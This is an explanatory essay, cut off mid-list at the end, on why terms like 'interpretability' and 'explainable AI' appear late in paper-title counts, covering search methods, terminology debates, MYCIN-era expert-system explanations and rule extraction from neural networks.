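# Why the word "interpretability" was slow to appear in machine-learning papers, and how "explainable AI" became common

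## What is the puzzle, and what do the words mean?

Interpretability research looks for ways to let people understand what a computer model does with the data it receives. Many researchers call the field explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. It is now a large branch of machine learning. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, dates it to the early 1990s at least, and remarks that many of its papers have neither "interpretable" nor "explainable" in the title. Counting papers by title can therefore make the field look newer than it is. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the paper titles of twelve leading computer science conferences for forms of "explain" and "interpret". After removing irrelevant results, they had 5 papers from 2014, 3 from 2015,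 and 361 for the whole period from 2014 to 2020.

### Models and black boxes

In machine learning, a model is a procedure that takes facts about a case and returns a prediction. A training algorithm, rather than a person, works out the procedure by adjusting the model until its predictions closely fit the known outcomes of many past cases. For example, FICO, an American credit-scoring company, released about 10,000 anonymized applications for home equity credit lines for a public competition. Each record listed 23 facts ("features") about the applicant and whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account. A model trained on these records takes the same 23 facts about a new applicant and estimates the risk of falling that far behind.

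Researchers call a model a black box when people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow what happens in between. According to Rudin, this can happen because the calculation is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested after release, is a trade secret, but Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could follow it if the owner published it. A large neural network is too complicated to follow even when its owner has published every number in it. Complexity is also a matter of degree and depends on who is looking. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, therefore prefer a continuous spectrum of understanding to a sharp line between black boxes and other models.

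Many models need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, mention systems that sort mail by postal code and systems that choose advertisements. They argue that explanation is unnecessary where mistakes have no serious consequences or where long use has shown that the system works. Explanation is needed when the people who set the task could not write down everything they wanted from the model. Accuracy on past cases is easy to score, but fairness to loan applicants and safety in unforeseen situations are much harder.

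Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives nearly the same diagnosis and retells a medical case that shows what can go wrong. A model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that had lowered their risk. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since the pattern makes predictions on those records more accurate, so someone had to examine how the model used asthma.

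People affected by a decision have their own reasons to want it explained, and European law gives them some support. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union announced its ruling that such a customer is entitled to an account of the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form that the customer can understand and challenge. Handing over the algorithm does not meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

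### Two ways to understand a loan decision

Suppose a bank wants a model that approves or refuses small loans. It could train one that is short enough to read. The rules below are invented, but they follow the pattern of a real model, in Rudin's paper, that predicts arrests from age, sex and prior offences.

1. If the applicant missed two or more payments in the past year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant's debts exceed half a year's income and the applicant has held the current job for less than a year, refuse.
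3. Otherwise, if the loan is larger than a year's income, refuse.

Everyone else gets the loan. Suppose an applicant missed one payment, has debts equal to 60% of a year's income, started the current job eight months ago and wants a modest sum. Rule 1 does not apply but rule 2 does, so the model refuses the loan. The applicant can check this by hand and see that four more months in the job would have changed the answer. An algorithm chose the rules and cut-offs from data, so this is a machine-learning model, even though it looks like something a loan officer might have written. Rudin and others call such a model inherently interpretable.

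The bank could train a neural network instead. A network passes the applicant's features through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the answer to the next layer. Even a small network with 23 inputs, two layers of a hundred units and one output contains 12,601 adjustable numbers. The bank could print them all, but the applicant would learn nothing from reading them.

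The bank can describe the network from the outside. An analyst invents 10,000 applicants, runs them through the network, records its decisions, and trains a short list of rules on them. The resulting rules might be to refuse anyone who missed two or more payments or whose debts exceed half a year's income. This summary is a post-hoc explanation, a second, simpler model that is made after the network has been trained and stands in for it. Its quality depends on its *fidelity*, meaning how closely it agrees with the network. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer for applicant $x$ and $g(x)$ is the summary's answer, one simple measure of fidelity is the share of applicants for whom $g(x) = f(x)$. If the two agree on 9,100 of the 10,000 invented applicants, fidelity is 0.91, and for the other 900 the summary explains a decision that the network did not make. The three-rule model has no such gap because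 the model is itself the explanation.

Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2018) tried this on real loans in *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring*, using 1,328 mortgages that the Spanish bank BBVA had granted in Mexico. They trained a complex model, made up of many decision trees, that correctly predicted whether borrowers repaid in 79% of test cases. They then generated a million artificial applicants, labelled them with the complex model's answers and trained a single decision tree on the result. This copy was right in about 74% of test cases on average. Since 77% of the borrowers repaid, a bank that predicted repayment for everybody would have been right more often than the copy. These figures measure how accurately the models predicted repayment, not the copy's fidelity, which is how closely it matched the original model. Unceta and colleagues also wanted to use the copy in place of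 the original, so that it would make the decisions itself instead of describing another model.

A post-hoc explanation can also cover a single decision, such as why a lender rejected a particular loan. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this *local* interpretability and contrast it with *global* interpretability, which concerns the patterns in the model as a whole. Local explanations can conflict. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes notices that might come with a credit score. In one, the user's low credit usage is a good sign, while in another, having fewer than five open accounts looks risky. The user can't tell from these notices whether to borrow more or less, and the formula that would settle the question is secret.

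### The vocabulary

Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present ...", a definition that many later authors repeat. They based it on a dictionary entry for "interpret" and conceded that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive. Under their definition, interpretability depends on the person, so a list of rules may be interpretable to a loan officer but baffling to an applicant. Because the definition includes the verb "explain", it cannot separate interpretability from explainability, and both of the bank's options can satisfy it.

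*Explainability*, in its plain sense, is how far someone can give reasons for a model's outputs. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, treat it as broader than interpretability and require an explanation to be both understandable to people and faithful to the model. By that standard, a clear but inaccurate summary of the bank's network does not explain it. *Explainable AI* was first a name for systems that give understandable reasons for what they do, and later also became the name of the research field.

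*Comprehensibility* is older and comes from the part of machine learning that worked with symbols and rules. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, trace it to Ryszard Michalski. He wanted learning programs to produce descriptions like those a human expert might write after seeing the same cases, made of parts that a reader can take in whole, like the three loan rules.

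*Intelligibility* is a near-synonym of interpretability. Authors use it especially for additive models, which score each feature separately and add up the scores, so that a reader can plot every part. The lending model of Chen and colleagues has parts of this kind. One of its features is an "external risk estimate", where low values mean higher risk. A value below 64 adds 1.799 points of risk, a value of 81 or more subtracts 1.094, and the contribution changes in steps between them.

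Lipton uses *transparency* to mean the opposite of a black box, and distinguishes three forms of it. In the first, a person can work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. In the second, each input, weight and step has a meaning that someone can put into words. In the third, people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, such as that it always reaches the same solution. The first form depends heavily on the model's size. A person could easily work through three rules but not three thousand, and Lipton points out that a very long list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

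Authors disagree about the boundaries between these words. For Lipton, interpretability includes both transparency and post-hoc explanation, even when the explanation does not reveal how the model works. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models designed with a constrained form that people can use or follow, and puts second models fitted to black boxes under "explainable". Lipton would therefore say that the bank's network, with its short summary, has a kind of interpretability, while Rudin would say that it has none, even with the summary.

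Other authors have not settled on either usage. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) divides the terms much as Rudin does. Nauta and colleagues treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing, partly to avoid excluding work because of its terminology. Sokol and Flach list seventeen common terms in the area, many of which authors use interchangeably, and complain of circular definitions, in which one listed term is used to define another.

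This is a practical problem for anyone counting papers. In 1995 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik presented "Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks" at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper is about describing a trained neural network with a decision tree, which is almost exactly the bank's second option. In 2012 Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and Johannes Gehrke published "Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression" at KDD, a leading data-mining conference. Both conferences are on Nauta and colleagues' list, but a title search for "explain" and "interpret" would miss both papers even if it covered both years.

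### Three possible answers

Nauta and colleagues suggested that their early figures may be low because the topic was less popular or because authors did not yet use the terms. The conferences have also grown since then, which could be a third reason.

A search by subject, whatever the words used, suggests that more than a few people were working on the problem. Doshi-Velez and Kim noted in early 2017 that Google Scholar found more than 20,000 publications related to interpretability in machine learning from the previous five years. Many of these may mention the subject only in passing, since Google Scholar covers far more than twelve conferences and looks beyond titles. The five years also include 2016, when the conference counts had begun to rise. Even after a heavy discount, the number would still be large.

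If researchers used other words, the missing papers should appear under terms such as "comprehensible", "intelligible" and "rule extraction", at the same conferences and in the same years. The titles from 1995 and 2012 show that this could happen, but not how often it did.

The remaining possibility is that there were fewer papers of every kind. If a conference accepts 400 papers, 4 of them about explaining models, and a few years later accepts 2,000, 20 of them on that topic, the count has risen fivefold but the share is still 1%. To distinguish growth in the topic from growth in the field, we have to compare the raw counts with the total number of papers. More than one of these possibilities may be partly true.

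Whichever mixture is right, it does not show that interest was falling before 2015. Interest may have been lower in 2014 than in 2020 simply because it grew in between. A decline would mean that interest had once been higher, but Nauta and colleagues' series begins only in 2014, and its drop from 5 papers to 3 is too small to show a decline. Sokol and Flach call the recent work a "renaissance", which suggests an earlier lull. They trace the field to the 1990s, or to the 1970s if one counts expert systems (programs that reason from hand-written rules), so evidence of any such lull has to come from the 1990s and 2000s.

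## How few early papers were there, and what can the counts show?

Nauta and colleagues wanted to know how researchers test whether an explanation is good, so they needed a few hundred papers that they could read properly. They were not trying to date the field, and the yearly counts are a by-product. Several of their choices made sense for studying evaluation but make the counts harder to use as a history of the field.

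### How the search worked

The twelve conferences all have the top grade in CORE, a ranking of computer science conferences. AAAI and IJCAI cover artificial intelligence in general, while NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018), ICML and ICLR specialize in machine learning. CVPR and ICCV are about computer vision, KDD and ICDM about data mining, ACL about language, SIGIR about information retrieval and WWW about the web. On 4 May 2021, Nauta and colleagues searched DBLP, an online bibliography of computer science, for papers from 2014 to 2020 whose titles contained a word beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". The search matches words such as "explainable", "explanation", "interpretability" and "interpreting".

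The search returned 606 papers. The reviewers removed 112 that were not full conference papers, such as workshop papers, tutorials and demonstrations, and screened the other 494. They kept a paper only if it introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine-learning model. That ruled out another 133, over a quarter of those screened, because "explain" and "interpret" are ordinary English words and these papers used them for other things, such as explaining a set of data rather than a model. Of the remaining 361, 312 introduced a new method.

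The reviewers knew they were missing papers. Their search skipped papers whose titles used only "intelligibility" or "transparency", or named only a technique, such as feature attribution (scoring how much each input contributed to an output). When they searched beyond titles, common words such as "explain" returned a great many irrelevant results. With limited time, they preferred high *precision*, meaning that most of what a search returns is relevant, to high *recall*, meaning that the search finds most of the relevant papers. This does little harm to a study of how people evaluate explanations, as long as the missing papers resemble the ones found, but it matters a great deal for a history of the field, because the share of missing papers may have changed from year to year.

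The review's bibliography lists only some of the papers in the count, including three of the eight early ones. At ACL in 2014, Alona Fyshe and colleagues presented "Interpretable Semantic Vectors from a Joint Model of Brain- and Text-Based Meaning". At KDD the same year, Mohamed Ghalwash and colleagues had a paper on "interpretable early decision making", and at AAAI in 2015, Been Kim and colleagues had one on a "scalable and interpretable data representation". In each title, "interpretable" describes something the researchers had built. None of the three titles contains any form of "explain".

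A different decision about one paper would change the 2015 count by a third, though a few debatable decisions hardly matter among 361 papers. Two reviewers checked 81 of the papers, most of them doubtful cases, and disagreed about 13. Chance alone could also produce the drop from 5 to 3. If each of eight papers is equally likely to fall in either of two years, the split will be at least as uneven as 5 to 3 about 73% of the time.

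Conference reviewing adds more luck to the counts. As chairs of NIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other had accepted (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The chairs of NeurIPS 2021 repeated the experiment at a much larger conference, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023) reports nearly the same result. So with different reviewers, a count of five papers could easily have been three or seven, even if researchers had written the same papers.

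### The two suggested reasons

Nauta and colleagues cite Rudin's article when they suggest that the topic was less popular or the terms were "not yet used". But Rudin wrote only that older papers "often" lack such words in their titles. A paper can use a word in its text without having it in the title, so Rudin's remark doesn't imply that researchers weren't yet using the terms.

An earlier version of the article, *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), makes the same remark more strongly, without "often". Rudin adds in a footnote that someone who read only papers with "interpretable" in the title would see "only a small tip of a huge iceberg of literature". The final version, which Nauta and colleagues cite, omits the footnote.

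Nauta and colleagues' suggestion that the words were "not yet used" can't be literally true. The eight early papers were counted because they had the words in their titles. Nauta and colleagues also chose 2014 as their starting year partly because annual meetings devoted to explainability or interpretability began then. A milder version, that few authors yet put the words in titles, is quite plausible and much closer to what Rudin wrote.

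Rudin's article gives her impression of the literature's size, but neither version offers a count. She had worked on such models for years and knew the literature, but she also had a reason to stress its size, since part of her complaint was that newcomers overlooked it. The literature she describes also spans several decades and "various fields". Many of the papers must have appeared in statistics or medical journals, or at smaller conferences, so a search of twelve computer science conferences would miss them whatever their titles were. The search would also miss both versions of Rudin's article, even though its title contains "Explaining" and "Interpretable", because the first appeared at a workshop and the second in a journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

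### Three numbers behind every count

For any one year, the number of relevant papers that a title search finds at a set of conferences is

$$\text{papers found} = N \times s \times w$$

where $N$ is the number of all papers that the conferences published that year, $s$ is the share of those papers that are on the topic, and $w$ is the share of on-topic papers with one of the searched words in the title. The last number is the recall of the search, as far as these conferences are concerned. The formula assumes that someone has already thrown out the irrelevant results, as Nauta and colleagues did. Growth in the field raises $N$, growth in interest raises $s$, and a change in vocabulary raises $w$. The count goes up in all three cases.

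Only $N$ is easy to look up. NIPS accepted 414 papers in 2014, according to Cortes and Lawrence, and 1,898 in 2020, according to NeurIPS (2020), a 4.6-fold increase. ICML grew 3.5-fold, from 309 papers in 2014 (ML Anthology, *ICML 2014*) to 1,088 in 2020 (Synced, *ICML 2020 Announces Accepted Papers*, 2020). Even if interest and vocabulary had not changed, a title search at these two conferences should have found about four times as many papers in 2020 as in 2014.

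The review by Nauta and colleagues cites at least 21 of its included papers from NeurIPS 2020 and at least 10 from ICML 2020. Together these are at least 31 of the 2,986 papers at the two conferences, or slightly over 1%. At the same rate, the 723 papers at NIPS and ICML in 2014 would have included seven or eight. They included three at most, because the review counted five papers across all twelve conferences that year, and two of those came from ACL and KDD. The product $s \times w$ was therefore at least two and a half times as large in 2020 as in 2014. But these numbers are small, and even if the true rate had been the same in both years, three or fewer papers would have turned up in 2014 about one time in seventeen.

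Counting papers across all twelve conferences gives a rougher but more decisive comparison. The count averages 4 papers a year for 2014 and 2015 and about 71 a year for 2016 to 2020, nearly eighteen times as many. If all twelve conferences had grown as fast as NeurIPS did between 2014 and 2020, growth would account for a factor of 4.6, leaving a factor of about 4 for $s$ and $w$ to explain. This probably overstates the field's growth, since it applies the size that NeurIPS reached in 2020 to all five years. ICLR must have grown faster than NeurIPS, having started only in 2013, but it was still small in 2014. The larger field therefore explains a good part of the rise, but not all of it.

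The counts can't show whether the change was in interest or in vocabulary. Suppose the search found one paper from NIPS 2014 (the real number is between zero and three) and 21 from NeurIPS 2020. The percentages in the table below are invented, and both rows for 2014 are consistent with finding one paper that year.

| | All papers ($N$) | On the topic ($s$) | Searched word in title ($w$) | Papers found |
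|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, if the topic was already common | 414 | 1.2% | 20% | 1 |
| 2014, if the topic was still rare | 414 | 0.26% | 92% | 1 |
| 2020 | 1,898 | 1.2% | 92% | 21 |

In the first row, five of the 414 papers are about understanding models, and four of them use other words in their titles. In that case, researchers were as interested in 2014 as in 2020, relative to the size of the conference, and only the titles changed. In the second row, about one paper is about understanding models, and interest grew more than fourfold. A more careful search of titles wouldn't show which row is nearer the truth. To find out what $w$ was in 2014, someone has to look for relevant papers by a method that doesn't depend on their titles.

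### Relevant papers that the search misses

The search missed some well-known papers from the same years and conferences, as a quick check of three examples shows.

- Rich Caruana and colleagues presented "Intelligible Models for HealthCare" at KDD in 2015. This is the paper from which Lipton took the case of the pneumonia patients with asthma.
- Been Kim, Cynthia Rudin and Julie Shah presented "The Bayesian Case Model" at NIPS in 2014. Their model sorts cases into groups, and describes each group by one typical real case and the features that matter in it.
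- Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi presented "Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them" at CVPR in 2015. They reconstructed pictures from the numbers inside a vision network to see what information each layer keeps.

None of these titles or subtitles contains a word that begins with one of the three stems. Mahendran and Vedaldi's paper is the most debatable example, because it is about what a network represents, not why it makes a particular decision. But Nauta and colleagues count generated images of a network's internal representations as a type of explanation, so the paper would have had a good chance of passing their screening.

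The search found eight papers from 2014 and 2015 and missed at least three, so its recall for those years was at most 8 out of 11, or 73%. Each further missed paper would lower that ceiling. The check can't estimate the true recall, which could be 70% or 10%, because people remember famous papers, and anyone who looks for titles without the searched words will find titles of that kind.

The check also doesn't show that the search worked less well in the early years, as the vocabulary explanation requires. Nauta and colleagues cite relevant later papers, from the conferences they searched, that their search could not have caught. These include "Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" (ICML 2017), "Optimized Risk Scores" (KDD 2017), "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (NeurIPS 2018) and "Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks" (NeurIPS 2020). Even in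 2020, when the words were common, some authors did without them.

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) lists the ten computer science papers that explainable-AI papers within computer science cite most. This is a slightly fairer sample because the papers were selected by citations rather than by their titles. Six of the ten have one of the three stems in the title. The other four include the two oldest papers on the list, "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" and "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks", which both first circulated in 2013. We would expect this pattern if the searched words were still catching on, though ten very famous papers are a poor guide to hundreds of ordinary ones. The count would have missed the two early papers whatever their titles, since one appeared at a workshop and the other at ECCV, a computer vision conference that is not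 among the twelve.

These examples also show that the number of early papers depends on which work is considered on topic. In 2013, researchers who made pictures of what a vision network responds to had little reason to think they were in the same field as researchers who built short lists of rules for doctors. A later reviewer who puts both under "explainable AI" will find more early papers than either group would have recognized. Including both is reasonable if the question is whether people were trying to understand models, but the reviewer then has to count papers from 2020 just as broadly.

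A proper test would have two people read all 414 abstracts from NIPS 2014 with the titles hidden, mark the ones about understanding a model, and then check the titles. They would have to do the same for 2020. A small sample would not be enough, because if about 1% of papers are on the topic, 400 abstracts would include only about four relevant ones, too few to estimate how often a given word appears in their titles. Reading all of NeurIPS 2020, or several conferences from each year, would give a usable answer.

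### Why other counts give different dates

Other researchers have plotted their own counts, and they put the start of the boom in different years. In December 2019, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues searched titles, abstracts and keywords across all subjects in Scopus, a large database of academic publications. They saw a "latent need" for interpretable models over the years, but concluded that interest in techniques for explaining AI had spread through the research community only from 2017.

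Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, say that the field "really took off (around 2015)". They base this on searches they made in August 2020 for the phrases "Interpretable Machine Learning" and "Explainable AI" in Web of Science, another publication database, and in Google's record of what people search for. One of their two graphs is described in the text as showing papers published with these terms but in the caption as a citation count, so it isn't clear which it measures.

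Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada found exponential growth in the number of papers in their widely cited 2018 survey. Nauta and colleagues mention this finding but did not see it in their own set of papers, where the number rose steadily from 2016 and jumped markedly in 2018. Growth was exponential at only some of the conferences they covered, such as ACL and ICML.

Jacovi built the largest collection of these, with 5,199 papers up to the end of 2022. He first searched titles and abstracts on Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, for 20 terms, including "explainability", "interpretable model", "feature importance" and "saliency". He required papers to match at least two terms, because a single term let in too many irrelevant papers. In a random sample of 100 results, 99 were relevant. He then added papers from other researchers' lists, and papers that cited, or were cited by, those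 he already had.

| Count | Where it looked | What it looked for | Growth reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | Titles at twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | Words beginning "explain", "explanat" or "interpret" | Steady from 2016, with a jump in 2018 |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus, to December 2019 | Terms for explainable AI and related ideas | Widespread interest from 2017 |
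| Molnar and colleagues | Web of Science and Google searches, to August 2020 | Two names for the field | Take-off around 2015 |
| Jacovi | Titles and abstracts in Semantic Scholar, plus lists and citations, to December 2022 | At least two of 20 terms | Growth in general, with spikes outside computer science in 2016, 2018 and 2021 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the search terms. Authors could call a model, a rule or a word vector "interpretable" without belonging to any movement, but they couldn't use "explainable AI" as the name of a field before the field had that name. A search for "explainable AI" therefore shows when the name came into use, and will miss earlier work by people who had never heard of it. The title of Fyshe and colleagues' paper on semantic vectors matches Nauta and colleagues' search but contains neither of the phrases that Molnar and colleagues used. The paper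 would also be unlikely to meet Jacovi's two-term rule, since "interpretable" by itself is not among his 20 terms.

The counts also measure different activities. Counts of papers at selective conferences reflect what researchers wrote and reviewers accepted, while Google search figures cover anyone's searches, including those of students and journalists. Papers gather citations for years, so citation counts can keep rising even if nobody writes new papers on the topic. The last point on a curve can also be too low, because databases take time to add papers or because the year isn't over. Molnar and colleagues looked up their figures in August, with more than four months of the year to go, and Jacovi warns that readers may need to treat 2022 as a partial year.

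Two people with the same numbers could disagree about when the field took off. If the number of papers doubled every year, from 5 in 2014 to 320 in 2020, the first three bars would be hardly visible on a chart that ran to 2020, and the boom would seem to begin in 2017 or 2018. If the chart stopped in 2017, when there were 40 papers, the boom would seem to begin in 2015 or 2016. Growth at a constant rate has no starting point, so where it seems to start depends on the scale of the chart. This may partly explain why the growth Adadi and Berrada reported looks different from the growth Nauta and colleagues reported. A survey published in 2018 could cover only the first part of the rise, when a few extra papers made a large percentage difference.

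Jacovi's collection also gives a rough idea of how many papers a search by terms misses. His first search found 3,101 papers, about 60% of the final collection. He found another 709 by following citations and applying the same two-term rule, and 1,414 more by checking other people's lists and the 2,000 papers that his collection cited most. The first search's true recall must be lower than 60%, since the final collection is incomplete. Jacovi acknowledges that the collection favours computer science, influential papers and papers that use his terms.

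He also writes that the terminology is much more recent than the research, and that automatic searches have become more reliable because authors have recently converged on the same keywords. In the formula above, $w$ has therefore been rising. A search with fixed terms finds a larger share of the relevant papers each year, so every curve in the table climbs faster than the research does. Jacovi doesn't measure how much faster, and a search for the new keywords can't show it, because it misses the early papers that used other words.

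## Which words did earlier researchers use?

We can find the early papers that used other words by starting with the groups that tried to make programs understandable before 2014 and checking what each called the work.

### Explanation in expert systems

Expert systems followed hand-written rules that their builders got from specialists. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford University in the 1970s, asked a doctor about a patient with an infection, estimated which bacteria were responsible and recommended antibiotics. Hansen and Rieger, in *Interpretability in intelligent systems*, report that it had about 200 rules in 1975 and 500 by 1983. They also report that its developers thought it obvious that doctors would accept such a program only if it gave convincing explanations. A doctor who didn't see the point of a question could therefore type WHY instead of answering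 it.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation with MYCIN. The program's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN printed that the answer would help determine the category of the organism. It then listed three facts already established: the organism was gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. Finally, it printed the rule it was checking. Under that rule, if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that the organism belonged to a particular family of bacteria.

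If the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up one level and showed the rule that required the category. The doctor could also move down by typing HOW and the number of a listed fact. For the oxygen fact, MYCIN named the rule that had led to it. For the staining result, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

These answers came from a record that MYCIN kept as it ran. Under each goal, it listed the rules it had tried and whether they had succeeded. When a rule needed a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal underneath. WHY printed the link to the goal above, and HOW printed the rules and goals below. MYCIN could put its rules into English because the programmers had built them all from 60 parts, each with a ready-made phrase and blanks to fill in. Its answers matched its reasoning exactly because it printed the rules it was actually using.

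Even so, the answers were often poor explanations. William Clancey, who built a tutoring program on top of MYCIN, was surprised by how little they helped students. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) found a similar weakness in the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis. This drug strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. When a user asked why the program wanted the patient's calcium level, it printed that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This was true, but it didn't explain what calcium had to do with the dose. Other answers described the program's bookkeeping, such as adding a condition to a list, because those steps were in the code too.

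In the spring of 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a number. Others asked for a reason, such as why the dose should go down temporarily (the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug). Others were confused by the program's own questions, including one who couldn't tell whether kidneys that were working badly but no worse than before counted as "stable". A program that translates its code into English can answer only questions about its method. The programmers knew the reasons behind the method, but these weren't in the code, and the program could run without them.

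Swartout solved this by having another program, XPLAIN, write the Digitalis Advisor and record how it did so. XPLAIN had medical facts about causes and effects, along with general principles for treating patients. One principle was that if a drug and a condition can both lead to the same danger, the doctor should check for the condition and give less of the drug if it is present. XPLAIN searched its facts for conditions that fitted, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a check for each. It recorded the facts and the principle behind each check.

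When a user asked why the new advisor needed the potassium level, it gave a medical reason. Low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. Digitalis does the same, and the result can be a dangerous loss of rhythm, so the advisor reduces the dose if potassium is low. Its answer about calcium was shorter and included the analogy with potassium. XPLAIN did not help users who were confused by a question. Hansen and Rieger describe the evidence that its explanations were better as anecdotal, though convincing.

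### When did "explainable" appear?

Clinciu and Hastie (2019), in *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology*, write that "the term explainable has existed since the mid-1970s". They cite a 1988 survey by Johanna Moore and William Swartout called "Explanation in Expert Systems", but they don't quote it or name any text from the 1970s that contains the word. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), the 1988 survey was about why existing explanation programs were narrow, inflexible and unresponsive, and it proposed a program that could hold a conversation with the user. The survey is good evidence that people were already working on explanation, but weak evidence of when the word "explainable" came into use.

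In the 1970s the usual word seems to have been "explanation". Scott, Clancey and colleagues begin *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (1977) by arguing that experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain what it does. Clancey recalls that in 1975, before the group called MYCIN an expert system, it described this work as research on "explanation and teaching". "Explainable" had appeared in the title of a conference paper by 1985, when Robert Neches, Swartout and Moore presented "Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems" at IJCAI. By 1991 the word was in the name of a framework that Swartout, Paris and Moore described in *Explanations in knowledge systems*. They had developed it as part of a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

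*Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain* (2023) instead credits the term "explainability" to a 2004 paper about an army training system. That paper introduced the name "XAI", but the adjective "explainable" had been in use since at least 1985. Clinciu and Hastie are right about the age of the problem, but 1985 is a safer date for the word than the mid-1970s, and an earlier example may well turn up.

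People who came from expert systems could even regard "interpretability" as the newer term. Preece (2018), discussing what machine learning could take from that older work, describes explainability as "now more commonly termed interpretability".

"Explanation" and "explainable" both match the stems that Nauta and colleagues used, so a similar search of 1980s papers would find titles containing them. The reviewers would have excluded most of those papers, because they wanted methods for explaining machine-learning models, whereas people had written MYCIN's rules by hand.

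### Comprehensible results from symbolic learning

Writing rules by hand is slow, and specialists often can't say what rules they follow. Ryszard Michalski and others therefore wrote programs that learned the rules from examples. In 1980 Michalski and Richard Chilausky reported that, for soybean diseases, rules learned from descriptions of cases gave better diagnoses than rules obtained by interviewing a plant pathologist.

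Michalski wanted people to be able to read the learned rules as if an expert had written them. In 1983 he made this a formal requirement, the "comprehensibility postulate". He also required each part of the description to be "directly interpretable in natural language". So he was already using "interpretable" in 1983, but to help define "comprehensibility", the word he preferred.

In 1988, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, proposed three grades of success for learning programs. By his *weak* criterion, a program learns if examples improve its performance on new cases. The *strong* criterion also requires the program to express what it has learned in explicit symbols. The *ultra-strong* criterion requires it to teach people what it has learned, so that they get better at the task. In the loan example, a neural network that predicts repayment well meets the weak criterion,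 and a program that prints three accurate rules meets the strong one. That program would meet the ultra-strong criterion only if loan officers judged applications better after reading its rules. Most later definitions of interpretability require only understanding, which is harder to measure than whether people improve.

Yves Kodratoff's "The Comprehensibility Manifesto" followed in 1994, in the journal *AI Communications*. Bibal and Frénay (2016), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations*, cited it for the statement that researchers often need to measure the "interpretability" of models. They evidently took "comprehensibility" and "interpretability" to mean the same thing, but a title search for "interpretability" would miss Kodratoff's paper.

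### Getting rules out of neural networks

A neural network trained to diagnose a disease contains no explicit rules that a person could read. From the late 1980s, researchers tried to derive such rules from trained networks, and called this "rule extraction". In 1995, Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle published a survey of these methods in *Knowledge-Based Systems*. They distinguished methods that examine a network's individual units from methods that use only its outputs, and proposed judging the extracted rules by accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility.

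Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, an article from 1997, show what extraction means with a network small enough to solve by hand. It has five inputs, $x_1$ to $x_5$, each of which is 1 for true or 0 for false. The network answers yes when

$$6x_1 + 4x_2 + 4x_3 + 0x_4 - 4x_5 - 9 > 0$$

If $x_1$ is false, the total can't exceed $4 + 4 - 9 = -1$, so every rule for "yes" must include $x_1$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both true, the total starts at 1. A true $x_3$ can only raise it, and $x_4$ makes no difference, but a true $x_5$ lowers it to $-3$. The network is therefore certain to answer yes only if $x_5$ is false, or if $x_3$ is true as well and makes up the loss. The same reasoning applies when $x_1$ and $x_3$ are true. This gives three rules. The answer is yes

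- if $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are true,
- if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true and $x_5$ is false, or
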